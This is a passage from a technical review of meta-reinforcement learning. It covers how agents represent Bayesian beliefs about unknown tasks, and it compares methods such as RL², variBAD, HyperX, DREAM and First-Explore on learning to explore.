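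Mess3 is a limited test case because each belief gives a different forecast for the next symbol, so steering the belief near the output may simply steer the forecast. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem in much larger models. It reports that moving the belief in a direction that leaves the next-token prediction unchanged still has a distinctive effect on the model's representations, which suggests that the belief is more than a copy of the forecast.

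*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences produced by interacting agents. The researchers replaced the model's representation of its belief about one agent with the representation for a different history. The resulting forecasts were almost as close to the correct Bayesian ones as the unaltered model's forecasts. Mixing the two representations in varying proportions gave evidence that the model had learned a general relation between beliefs and forecasts instead of memorising cases.

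Interventions can also mislead. Emneby and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that pushing a network into a state that never occurs naturally may activate pathways it doesn't normally use. The same concern applies to the bandit agents of Mikulik and colleagues, whose memories were mostly set to average values. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a candidate set of internal states must predict transitions on new data, and changing a state must have the specific effect expected of it. The benchmark also includes an untrained transformer for comparison.

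### What a reward-maximising agent can forget

An agent trained on reward may need to store less information than a predictor. In the earlier five-pull choice between arm A, which has a uniform prior, and arm B, which is known to have an average reward of 0.55, the Bayes-optimal policy starts with A. It switches to B if the first pull is a loss, if the first three pulls are a win and then two losses, or for the last pull if A has two wins and two losses. At these points, A's expected success rate is 1/3, 2/5 and 1/2 respectively.

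In all three cases, the agent should pull B until the end of the trial. B's payoffs provide no information about A, so A never becomes worth another try. An optimal agent can therefore merge the three cases into one memory state that means "pull B from now on". Nobody could recover the posterior for A from that state, but the agent would lose no reward by merging them.

In general, two histories can share a memory state if some optimal policy acts the same way after both, whatever happens next. The full belief is always enough to choose well, but it is often more than the agent needs. For example, if one fixed action were best in every task, the agent would not need to remember its history.

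Training for reward doesn't require the agent to forget, either. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained agents to estimate the value of each action in mazes and navigation problems where part of the environment's state was hidden. To measure what the agents retained, the researchers estimated during training the mutual information between the network's memory and the correct belief. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

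Lambrechts and colleagues found that, during training, the mutual information between the network's memory and the belief rose for variables that mattered to the choice of action and fell for those that didn't. Training therefore discarded irrelevant information in their experiments. Agents also earned more reward when their architecture could reach higher mutual information with the belief. However, the hidden variables were part of the environment's state, not tasks drawn from a distribution.

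Agents that estimate the value of every action need more information than agents that only choose. In the five-pull example, the value of going back to A depends on A's record even after the switch to B, so an agent that estimates values has to keep that record, while one that outputs only its choice can drop it. Failing to decode a full posterior from an agent that only chooses is therefore no evidence that it acts suboptimally. Training on reward alone may not make the posterior decodable, which is one reason to add a prediction objective, as in the predictive-coding version of RL².

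## Training the agent to form an explicit belief

An RL² agent learns from reward alone both how to summarise its history and how to act on that summary. Task-inference methods separate the two. One part of the network learns to predict observations and rewards, which it can do well only by inferring the task. A separate policy then learns to act on the resulting belief.

### How variBAD works

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, represent the unknown task by a latent variable m, a short vector whose meaning the network develops during training. The system has three parts:

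- The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the history h_t and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution q(m | h_t). This is the agent's approximate posterior.
- The decoder takes a value of m with a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward.
- The policy receives the environment's state and the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation, and chooses an action.

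The policy's input is therefore a learned version of the BAMDP's hyperstate. Training needs no task labels, because the decoder's targets are the states and rewards the agent observes anyway.

Ideally, the encoder and decoder would maximise log p(τ), the log-probability of the trajectory under the model. That would mean summing over every possible m, so Zintgraf and colleagues maximise a quantity that can't exceed it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

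log p(τ) ≥ E_{q(m|h_t)}[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( q(m | h_t) ‖ p(m) ).

The first term is high when values of m drawn from q let the decoder predict well. The second term penalizes moving the belief away from the prior p(m). The first prior is a standard Gaussian, and at each later step the prior is the previous step's q.

The earlier example of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.8 and 0.2, shows why this bound trains the encoder to infer. After one head, log p(τ) is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If q equals the exact posterior, 80:20, the first term is −0.500 and the penalty is 0.193, so the bound reaches −0.693. If q stays at 50:50, the bound is −0.916.

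VariBAD differs from this simple case because its decoder has to predict the whole trial, including future steps, while its encoder receives only the history so far. This encourages m to carry information about states the agent hasn't visited, and it makes the best q differ from the exact posterior. With one more toss to come, the q that maximises the average bound gives the more likely coin a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.80. Using the previous q as the prior while still decoding past steps distorts q further because it counts old evidence more than once. The policy can learn to allow for these distortions as long as different beliefs still produce different Gaussians, but q is better treated as a learned summary of the belief than as a calibrated posterior.

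The full objective adds the two kinds of training together:

E[ J(π) + λ Σ_t ELBO_t ],

where J(π) is the return and λ sets the weight on prediction. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues found that the encoder doesn't usually need a training signal from the return, so reward trains only the policy. Soufi Enavati and colleagues give reasons for this separation. Reward gradients are noisy, and they would tie the belief to whatever the current policy happens to find useful, so that its meaning kept shifting during training. Once training ends, the decoder has no further role. The encoder and policy then run with fixed weights, as in RL².

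Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate the result with a grid that has a goal in an unknown cell. The agent has six episodes of 15 steps and returns to the bottom left corner after each one. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode, does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. Posterior sampling, which is Thompson sampling applied to whole tasks, picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there and then picks another. It revisits cells it has already ruled out and needs six episodes to match the informed agent. Averaged over 20 training runs, VariBAD matched the informed agent from the third episode. Posterior sampling is a weak baseline, and a harder test is to compare VariBAD with an agent of the same design trained only on reward, to see whether prediction helps.

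### A matched comparison on six kinds of task

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues ran this test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, using tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could compute. Their predictive agent resembles variBAD, but its decoders predict only the next observation and reward, and its latent variable can change during a trial. A recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a bottleneck of 4 to 16 units, which holds the belief, and a small policy network reads the bottleneck. The RL² baseline has the same layers at the same sizes, including the bottleneck, but it has no decoders, and all of its layers are trained on reward.

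The six classes of task were:

- **Two-armed bandit.** The arms have uniform priors, and a trial has 40 pulls.
- **Dynamic bandit.** Each arm switches at random between two success rates over 300 pulls. In the symmetric version, both arms alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 and switch with probability 0.1 per step. In the other two versions, one arm has rates of 0.4 and 0.6, or switches half the time.
- **Stationary Tiger.** One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening a door gives −100 or 10. Listening costs 1 and indicates the tiger's side with an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.7.
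- **Dynamic Tiger.** The tiger also changes sides with probability 0.1 per step.
- **Oracle bandit.** This is a six-pull version of the eleven-armed bandit described earlier, in which the eleventh arm's reward reveals which other arm pays 5.
- **Latent goal cart.** The agent sets the velocity of a cart on a line. The goal is at +1 or −1, and the reward is a noisy measure of the distance to it.

Both agents approached the Bayes-optimal return on most of these tasks. Only the predictive agent did so on the oracle bandit and on the dynamic Tiger with a listening accuracy of 0.7.

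That Tiger task is so hard because a small error in the agent's belief can turn a profitable action into a losing one, as a short calculation shows. The agent must be 91% sure which side is safe for opening a door to break even. With an accuracy of 0.8, two agreeing reports raise an undecided agent's belief to 92%, and a long run of them raises it to 96%. With an accuracy of 0.7, the agent needs five agreeing reports in a row to pass 91%, and no number of them can raise its belief above 92.4%, because the tiger may have moved in the meantime. At that ceiling, opening the door gains only 1.7 on average.

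On the oracle bandit, RL² did learn to pull the eleventh arm first, but then failed to use the information consistently.

This failure needs explaining because Wang and colleagues had trained a reward-only agent that solved the five-pull version. Kuo and colleagues say that the earlier agent received the hint in a structured code with a separate input for each arm, whereas theirs received only the size of the reward. But Wang and colleagues also describe the hint as the size of the eleventh arm's reward. The difference may come from the training settings. If so, the result shows that prediction makes this policy easier to learn, but it doesn't rule out learning the policy from reward alone.

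### Equal returns, different memories

Kuo and colleagues then applied the two-way simulation test to both agents. As before, the state score measures translation error, and the output score compares behaviour from the translated states, here by the difference in return. Lower scores are better on both measures. The table shows state scores for the bottleneck layers, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Network to belief, RL² | Network to belief, predictive | Belief to network, RL² | Belief to network, predictive |
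|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, unequal rates | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Stationary Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The predictive agent's advantage is clearest in the last two columns. Its bottleneck contains little that the belief doesn't determine, so a translator can reconstruct the bottleneck from the belief alone. RL²'s bottleneck also retains details of the history that an ideal agent would drop. For the first two columns, Kuo and colleagues claim more than their full results support. On the dynamic bandit and both Tiger tasks in the table, RL² had a slightly lower average error in recovering the belief. Its memory contained the belief in those tasks,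 but in a less compact form.

Output scores differed less. For example, on the dynamic bandit with unequal rates, the belief-to-network score was 1.15 for RL² and 1.39 for the predictive agent in the same units. The gaps were largest on the harder tasks, such as the oracle bandit, where the scores were 12.01 and 3.26. So two agents can earn nearly the same reward while storing their histories quite differently.

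Two features of the test favour the predictive agent. First, Kuo and colleagues used histories generated by the Bayes-optimal agent, whereas Mikulik and colleagues used histories generated by the trained network. An RL² agent that never mastered the oracle bandit therefore had to represent histories it rarely produced itself. Second, the state score is a plain squared error, so it depends on the size of a network's activations as well as on what they encode.

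The narrow bottleneck alone doesn't explain the result, because RL² had one too. Prediction produced a compact belief at the point where the policy reads it, but the recurrent layer before that point remained redundant. In the two-armed bandit, this layer was harder to reconstruct from the belief in the predictive agent than in RL², with scores of 21.4 and 11.4 respectively.

### Why prediction helps

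A prediction error gives immediate, specific feedback. Suppose the eleventh arm gives a reward of 0.3, which means that arm 3 holds the 5. A network that ignores this hint predicts the average reward of 1.4 for either arm 3 or arm 7, while one that uses it predicts 5 for arm 3 and 1 for arm 7. Pulling either arm therefore trains the encoder to retain the hint, even if the policy doesn't yet use it. The return, by contrast, is one noisy total for six choices, and it rewards retaining the hint only when the later choices exploit it.

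Kuo and colleagues attribute the improved memories largely to prediction, based on two ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of the system). In one, they also trained the encoder with reward gradients. This slightly improved all four scores on the two-armed bandit but didn't consistently help on other tasks, so the encoder doesn't seem to need reward gradients.

The other ablation removed the KL penalty, which had a weight of only 0.01. On the two-armed bandit, the agent's bottleneck remained much closer to the belief than RL²'s, which supports the case for prediction. On the oracle bandit, however, prediction without the penalty was not enough. The network-to-belief state score rose from 0.08 to 24.4 and the belief-to-network output score from 3.26 to 59.3, both worse than RL²'s. The ablations didn't include an RL² agent with the penalty but without prediction, which would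 have shown how much the penalty contributes by itself.

Kuo and colleagues also report that the predictive agent generalises better. They trained agents on the dynamic Tiger with accuracy 0.7 and tested them at 0.8, where the predictive agent's return was −15.9 and RL²'s was −25.6. RL² had already fallen short on the training task, so the gap may reflect its weaker policy rather than worse generalisation. In another test, agents trained first on oracle bandits whose best arm was among arms 1 to 5, then on ones whose best arm was among arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the second set significantly faster.

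### Newer ways to compute and use the belief

A later planner by de Vries and colleagues changes how the agent uses its belief. It combines a variBAD-style Gaussian belief with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that simulates many possible futures, called particles, and concentrates on the promising ones. Each particle holds an environment state and a belief. At every simulated step, the planner draws an action from the policy, predicts a reward and next state, and updates the particle's belief with the network. It then weights the particles by reward and estimated future value, and replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. The weights also include a one-step Bayesian correction for errors in the learned belief. The actions the planner favours become training targets for the policy.

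Extra planning helped less consistently than the earlier summary suggests. In the gridworld, going from 8 particles and one step of lookahead to 32 particles and four steps clearly improved performance, but in function optimisation, adding particles slightly reduced it. The RL² baseline didn't learn at all, which de Vries and colleagues acknowledge may be due to poor tuning, so the experiment provides little evidence about how explicit beliefs compare with implicit ones.

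You and Kurniawati replace the approximate posterior with an exact one. They criticise ELBO training for noisy estimates and for posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly the same output for every task. In their system, a neural network turns each state, action and next state into a vector of features c. The reward is then a weighted sum of these features plus Gaussian noise, and the weights are what the agent doesn't know about the task. With suitable priors, the posterior has an exact formula. If the prior mean is zero and the matrix Λ describes the prior's precision, the posterior mean of the weights is

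w̄ = (Λ + Σ c_i c_iᵀ)⁻¹ Σ c_i r_i.

With one feature that always equals 1 and a prior precision of 1, a reward of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.45, and a second reward of 0.9 raises it to 0.6. A similar formula covers state transitions. The formulas use sums over the data, so the order of the data doesn't matter. The probability of the data also has an exact formula, so the features can be trained without an ELBO.

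On three simulated running tasks, this agent matched or beat RL² and variBAD with a tenth of their training steps. Its reinforcement learning algorithm was more data-efficient than theirs, but the agent also beat an earlier posterior-sampling agent that used the same algorithm. On two sets of robot-arm tasks, it had the highest average success rate, although MAML ranked slightly better per task on the smaller set.

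Exact inference doesn't make the agent's decisions Bayes-optimal, because the policy receives only the posterior means. Training became highly unstable when You and Kurniawati gave it the covariances, which describe the remaining uncertainty. They also rescale the means to a length close to 1. In the one-feature example, the estimates 0.45 and 0.6 would both become roughly 1, so the policy's input would be nearly the same after one observation as after two. With many features, the direction of the vector still carries information about the task, but optimal exploration also depends on how certain that information is.

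Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, address sparse rewards. If nearly every reward is zero, a decoder can predict rewards well without distinguishing the tasks. Their method, SimBelief, therefore learns a belief by comparing tasks. It measures how much two tasks differ in their predicted rewards, predicted next states and the actions that connect one state to the next, then trains the encoder so that distances between beliefs match these differences. The policy acts on a mixture of this belief and a more conventional one trained by reconstructing the agent's past.

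SimBelief did better than variBAD, RL² and three other methods on six sparse-reward tasks, with three training runs each. High returns relative to other methods don't establish Zhang and Qian's claim that its behaviour is near Bayes-optimal. The mixture depends on the similarity between tasks as well as the evidence for each task, so it isn't a posterior.

### What an explicit belief can cost

A belief module requires the designer to choose a form for the belief, which may not fit the true posterior. A Gaussian in d dimensions with independent components gives the policy 2d numbers, however complicated the posterior is. The decoder can interpret these numbers flexibly, so a Gaussian can represent "left or right, equally likely" even though its peak lies in the middle. This fails when there are too few numbers to distinguish different beliefs. On the oracle bandit, Kuo and colleagues found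 that latent variables with one or two dimensions led to low returns and poor scores, while larger ones, up to 32 dimensions, all worked about equally well.

Leaving out inputs can also remove information needed to identify the task. Soufi Enavati and colleagues infer the task from states and rewards, without actions, which separates the belief from the policy. This works in robotics, where successive states largely reveal the action. The same design would fail in a two-armed bandit, because a list of rewards doesn't show which arm produced each one.

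Prediction can also use capacity on irrelevant details. A decoder is trained to predict everything in its targets, whether or not it affects the best action, whereas the reward-trained agents of Lambrechts and colleagues discarded such details. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for agents that learn to predict a given description of the task. The description may omit something the policy needs, or include so much that the policy has to separate the useful part from the rest. One remedy is to first train a policy that is given the task, and then train the agent to predict that policy's internal representation of it. Beck and colleagues found significant benefits from using less than 5% of training for this step, but it requires task labels.

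### Stronger agents trained only on reward

Much of the apparent advantage of explicit beliefs may come from weak baselines. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) carefully tuned the architecture and settings of ordinary recurrent agents. These agents learned faster and reached higher returns than specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments where part of the state or task was hidden.

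Beck and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive for meta-reinforcement learning. The study included only one specialised method from that field, variBAD, and gave the recurrent agents extra tuning. On four simulated locomotion benchmarks, the recurrent agent did better than variBAD on one, about as well on another and significantly worse on two.

Their own experiments gave every method the same tuning budget and tested a different architecture, the recurrent hypernetwork. In a standard RL² agent, the policy network has fixed weights and receives the recurrent network's output as an input. In a recurrent hypernetwork, that output determines the policy network's weights, so each history can produce a different policy. The whole system is still trained on reward, without a prediction objective. At the start of training, every history produces the same policy, which keeps learning stable.

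This agent had the highest return on all three gridworlds. One of them was meant to favour task inference. It shows the goal only at the first step of each episode, and a prediction objective directly trains the network to store the goal. On the four locomotion benchmarks, the hypernetwork agent did better than the task-inference methods on two and matched the best of them on the other two. Those methods included variBAD with its own hypernetwork, so the architecture alone can't account for the lead. But each result is an average of only three training runs, with 68% confidence intervals, so small differences are unreliable.

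These results are consistent with the matched comparison by Kuo and colleagues, which held the architecture fixed and found that prediction helped on the hardest tasks and made the belief more compact. Beck and colleagues used a better architecture, and training on reward alone matched or beat the predictive methods on standard benchmarks. They compared returns, though, so it remains unclear whether the hypernetwork's memory holds anything like a minimal belief state. Running the hypernetwork on the oracle bandit and the hard dynamic Tiger, with the two-way simulation test, would show whether a better architecture can replace prediction on those tasks too.

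## Why training can miss the optimal exploration strategy

Prediction helps an agent retain information it has already seen, but it helps much less if the agent never looks for that information. Training on reward can produce such an agent even when its network could represent the Bayes-optimal policy. That policy maximizes the RL² objective, but the outer loop only makes small changes that improve the current policy, so it can stop at a worse policy that no small change improves.

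### A circular dependence

Suppose an agent can look at a clue at the start of each trial. Looking costs 1, and using the clue correctly earns an extra 4 later. The best policy looks every time and gains 3 overall. Let p be the probability that the agent looks, and q the probability that it then uses the clue correctly. Compared with never looking, its expected gain is

J = p(4q − 1).

The derivatives of J show how training changes each skill:

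∂J/∂p = 4q − 1 and ∂J/∂q = 4p.

Suppose the agent looks at the clue with probability p and, having looked, uses it correctly with probability q. Looking raises the return only if q is above 1/4, so training lowers p when q is below that. The agent can learn to use the clue only when it sees it, so the training signal for improving q is proportional to p. If p reaches zero while q is still below 1/4, neither improves any further.

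If training adjusts p and q directly, in small gradient steps, the agent finds the best policy only if p + q starts above 1/4. From p = 0.1 and q = 0.1, it stops looking when q has reached 0.14. From p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, p falls to 0.13 before q passes 1/4, and then both rise to 1. A real network has no separate settings for p and q, so the exact boundary won't apply, but the same two outcomes are possible.

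*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. According to *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023), it arises when good exploration sacrifices immediate reward and increases later reward only if the agent reliably exploits what it finds. An untrained agent doesn't exploit reliably, so it first learns to avoid exploring.

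Sparse rewards cause a related failure. If random behaviour almost never earns a reward, training has hardly any gradient to follow, rather than one that points away from exploration. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of exploration in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Task-exploration is what the trained agent does to learn about its current task, and meta-exploration is the search during training for a good way to do task-exploration. When rewards are frequent, random variation in single actions is often enough for meta-exploration. But it rarely produces a long search that lowers short-term reward, followed by correct use of the result.

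### Making exploration free

Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simple change to RL², called E-RL². They designate some episodes in each trial as exploratory. The network still receives the rewards from these episodes as inputs, but the return used for training leaves them out:

R_i = Σ_{j≥i} γ^j χ_j r_j,

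where χ_j is 0 in exploratory episodes and 1 in the others. An action in an exploratory episode therefore gets credit only for rewards in later, non-exploratory ones.

If the agent looks at the clue in an exploratory episode, whose rewards the objective ignores, the penalty of 1 drops out. The derivative with respect to p becomes 4q, so training never discourages looking. But it barely encourages looking when q is small, so each skill still depends on the other. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* adds that ignoring these rewards makes the training signal sparser.

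Stadie and colleagues tested E-RL² in Krazy World, a grid with eight types of square, including goals, deadly squares and locked ones. The colours of the squares and the effects of the movement commands could change from task to task. Agents had three exploratory episodes and were scored on the fourth and fifth. E-RL² had the best final score, although its results varied a lot early in training. RL² did comparatively poorly because it usually found one goal and then stopped exploring. In 20-by-20 mazes, E-RL² solved many and RL² only a few.

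However, the scoring favoured E-RL². RL² trained on the rewards from every episode, but the test counted only the last two, so part of the gap may come from this difference in objectives.

E-RL² ignores rewards from exploratory episodes, so its optimal policy is generally not Bayes-optimal for the whole trial. For example, it would give up 5 units of reward in those episodes for information that later adds only 4. This objective is appropriate if the agent has a practice period in which mistakes don't matter. Stadie and colleagues call E-RL² a "less principled" extension of RL².

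*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) trains search agents over a series of episodes and includes the same masking of exploratory rewards as an option. Masking helped on ASearcher, which requires several rounds of searching, but the method counts the rewards from every episode by default.

### Paying for novelty during training

HyperX, a method from Zintgraf and colleagues, keeps the original objective but adds temporary rewards for exploring. In the clue example, a bonus b for looking changes the derivative with respect to p to 4q − 1 + b. A bonus above 1 makes this positive for every q, so the agent keeps looking and has a chance to learn to use the clue. Training then gradually removes the bonus. If q has passed 1/4 by then, the derivative is positive without the bonus, and the agent still has an incentive to look.

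Because the bonuses fade to zero, the final objective is ordinary expected return, and its optimum is still the Bayes-optimal policy. Training isn't guaranteed to reach that policy, though. If the bonuses fade too soon, the agent can go back to not exploring.

HyperX builds on variBAD and gives the agent its main bonus for reaching unfamiliar combinations of environment state and belief. To measure unfamiliarity, it trains one network to match the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network on the combinations the agent has visited. The mismatch is large for new combinations and shrinks with repeated visits. A familiar state can count as new when the agent's belief has changed, which encourages the agent to act on what it has learned.

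Early in training, the learned belief is not yet informative, so its novelty is a poor signal for exploration. HyperX therefore adds a second bonus equal to the decoder's error in predicting the current reward and state. This bonus leads the agent to places where its belief model still lacks training data.

In one test, Treasure Mountain, a treasure lies somewhere on a circle. The agent can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb a mountain in the middle to see where the treasure is. Each step of the climb carries an extra penalty, but climbing leads to a higher return. HyperX learned to climb in all ten training runs, while RL² and variBAD always learned to walk around. HyperX still learned to climb in about 70% of runs with only the prediction-error bonus, but learned to walk around with only the novelty bonus.

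The most informative test used a simulated runner that had to discover whether the task was to run forwards or backwards. The agent had 200 steps and received no informative reward until it was more than five units from the start. The best strategy is to run far enough in one direction to find out, then turn around if necessary. The exact belief about the direction is easy to calculate because it stays at 50:50 until the first informative reward and then becomes certain, so Zintgraf and colleagues could give it directly to some agents.

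| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| RL² | −0.7 |
| VariBAD | −1.1 |
| Exact belief, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new states | 639 |
| Exact belief, bonus for new combinations of state and belief | 824 |
| HyperX | 819.6 |

Even with the exact belief, the agent failed until it received an exploration bonus, because without the bonus it rarely reached the rewards that would have changed its belief. In the oracle bandit, by contrast, RL² did learn to pull the informative arm.

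### Training the two skills separately

Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, lets the agent learn each skill without relying on the other. It requires a label for each training task. An encoder turns the label into a vector z, and an exploitation policy learns to earn reward using z. In the clue example, this is like giving the agent the clue in every trial, so q can improve even if p is zero. A penalty on the information in z encourages the encoder to drop task details that don't affect reward.

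A separate exploration policy learns to gather the information contained in z. At each step, its reward is

log q(z | history after the step) − log q(z | history before the step) − c,

where q(z | history) is now a decoder's estimate of z from the exploration so far, and c is a small charge for time. If z could take four equally likely values and a single look identified the right one, that look would earn ln 4, or about 1.39, less the time charge. It would earn this however badly the agent used the information. At test time there is no label, so the decoder supplies z.

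In the main test, four coloured buses led to different corners of a grid, and grey buses led nowhere useful. The agent had one exploratory episode to learn where the coloured buses went. DREAM rode three of them, worked out the fourth destination by elimination, and ignored the grey ones. Without the penalty on z, it wasted time on the grey buses. In another version, a map showed all the destinations, and DREAM learned to visit it. After a million training steps, E-RL² earned no more than the best policy that doesn't explore.

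In a cooking task, where the agent had to find out which ingredients were in three fridges, E-RL² explored only sometimes and its return was 3.8 times lower than DREAM's. Removing the penalty for exploration was therefore not enough in either task, as we would expect from the derivative 4q. The averages come from only three training runs per method, but the differences in behaviour were large.

Liu and colleagues also analysed a small problem mathematically. One action in the exploratory episode reveals the task, and one action in the next episode earns the reward for that task. With eight actions and random choices in both episodes, the chance of choosing the right pair is 1 in 64. RL² has to see the right pair for each of eight tasks, which takes about 1,400 trials on average. DREAM can learn that the first action is informative without seeing the second succeed. For action sequences of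 length H, with |A| actions and |M| tasks, they proved that DREAM needs fewer samples than RL² by a factor of at least order |A|^H |M|. The proof assumes that the agents store values in tables instead of using neural networks, and that they choose actions uniformly at random during training.

DREAM's optimum isn't generally Bayes-optimal for the whole trial either, because rewards in its exploratory episode don't count, apart from a penalty for time. Liu and colleagues prove that if this episode is long enough and the agent can revisit every part of the environment, the agent then does as well as one told the task. If the episode is too short to discover everything, DREAM may investigate the wrong things, because its exploration reward measures the amount of information and not how useful it is. For example, it could prefer learning the answer to a question with four possible answers, which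 would add 0.1 to later reward, over learning the answer to a yes-or-no question, which would add 4.

Norman and Clune's First-Explore also trains two policies but needs no task labels. The exploit policy learns to maximise reward in a single episode, given the history of earlier exploration. The explore policy learns to produce episodes that increase the exploit policy's next return, regardless of the rewards earned while exploring. After training, Norman and Clune try different numbers of exploratory episodes, k, followed by exploitation for the rest of the trial, and keep the k with the highest total reward. Unlike E-RL², First-Explore would therefore not give up 5 units of reward for a clue worth 4, because k = 0 would give a higher total.

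This procedure optimises total reward only over the choice of k, so it can still miss the Bayes-optimal policy. In the earlier five-pull choice between an arm with a uniform prior and an arm with a known average reward of 0.55, First-Explore with perfectly trained policies would pull the unknown arm once and then stay with whichever arm looked better. Its average total reward would be 2.933. The Bayes-optimal policy averages 2.962 because it can switch arms after later results. Norman and Clune acknowledge the fixed switching point as a limitation. They also note that the explore policy looks only one exploit episode ahead, so it may miss discoveries that become useful only after further exploration.

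They tested First-Explore on three problems designed to punish early exploration:

- **Fixed-arm bandit.** One arm always pays 0.5, the others pay 0 on average across tasks, and a trial has 100 pulls.
- **Dark Treasure Rooms.** The agent can't see its surroundings. Hidden rewards range uniformly from −4 to 2, and a trial has ten episodes.
- **Ray Maze.** The agent can see three reward locations in a maze but not their values. Each has a 30% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gives −1.

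| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-arm bandit | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In the bandit, four of the five RL² training runs learned to pull only the sure arm and earned exactly 50, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3. The treasure rooms show why it is so hard for training to escape a strategy that avoids exploration. Visiting a new reward location earns -1 on average. One in three locations is good, and returning to a good one earns an average of 1 per later episode. Exploring in the first of ten episodes therefore raises total reward on average only if the agent returns to good locations more than a third of the time, even if it never revisits a bad one.

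Norman and Clune argue that HyperX mainly solves the problem of sparse rewards, because ordinary reward can still discourage exploration as HyperX's bonuses fade. Their results support this when exploring carries a large penalty. But climbing also carried a penalty in Treasure Mountain, so HyperX can overcome at least a modest one. First-Explore also did better than the other meta-learning methods when exploration didn't reduce immediate reward, so not all of its lead comes from overcoming such penalties.

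### When training on reward does find exploration

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) seem to contradict these results in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They trained a language model to estimate the value of each action in three-armed bandits, with no exploration bonus or separate exploration policy. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and an agent that knows the best arm scores 1, the model scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. In a gridworld whose layout stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, it scored 0.67.

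However, all the training data came from uniformly random actions. In the clue example, this fixes p at a positive value, so the agent can learn to use the clue even if looking seems unpromising at first. It then learns the correct value of looking. The experiment shows that maximising reward can produce exploration when the data already contain exploration, but it doesn't test whether an agent that collects its own data would get stuck.

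Random data can also be very inefficient. Liu and colleagues analyze this kind of training, and RL² eventually finds the optimum in their small problem, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the action sequence it has to discover. Random actions keep training from getting stuck permanently, but they can delay finding the optimum. The delay is short in a three-armed bandit and could be impractically long in a large maze.

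*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes agents that learn to explore and then exploit by training on a distribution of tasks. A pretrained language model may already use the information it finds fairly well, which would put q above the threshold from the start and could make the circular dependence less of a problem. Testing this directly would require varying how well the model uses information before training begins.

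### Telling a failure from a task that needs little exploration

An agent that rarely explores may already be optimal. An optimal agent would also ignore a clue if getting it meant giving up 5 units of reward and using it gained only 4, and in some tasks the best policy doesn't learn at all.

The clearest evidence that training has missed the optimal strategy is another policy, even a suboptimal one, that scores higher on the same objective. Norman and Clune calculated that a hand-coded policy that explores for one episode and then exploits would score 1.78 in Dark Treasure Rooms, so an RL² agent scoring 0.2 is clearly suboptimal. Researchers can check that the network can represent the better policy by training it to imitate that policy, as Duan and colleagues did with the Gittins policy.

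If no better policy is available for comparison, an upper bound on the value of information can show whether exploration could improve the return. This bound is the return of an agent that is told the task minus the best return without exploration. If exploring would lose more return than this, the agent is right not to explore. Even if it would lose less, exploration may not improve the overall return, because the agent may be unable to find all the relevant information.

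On many standard benchmarks, better exploration would improve scores little. Zintgraf and colleagues found that variBAD already solved a navigation task and a set of robot-arm tasks with sparse rewards. Liu and colleagues note that when tasks differ only in something like the target running speed, simply trying different speeds is the best way to explore. A high score on such benchmarks doesn't show that an agent can learn to give up immediate reward in order to explore.

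Changing how much reward an agent gives up to explore is another useful test, but an optimal agent would also explore more if it gave up less. The bandit experiment avoids this ambiguity. When Norman and Clune reduced the sure arm's payoff from 0.5 to 0, RL² learned to explore and earned a high total reward. The same choices would earn at least as much with the sure arm at 0.5, so the agents that earned a total of 50 had missed a better policy.

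Trial length matters for the same reason. If the agent can use a clue m times, gaining 4 each time, it needs to use it correctly only 1/(4m) of the time for looking to be worthwhile. Longer trials therefore make the trap easier to escape. In Rentschler and Roberts's bandits, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.04 as the average task length fell from 30 episodes to one. With a new task after every episode, the agent has nothing useful to carry forward, so the low score isn't a training failure.

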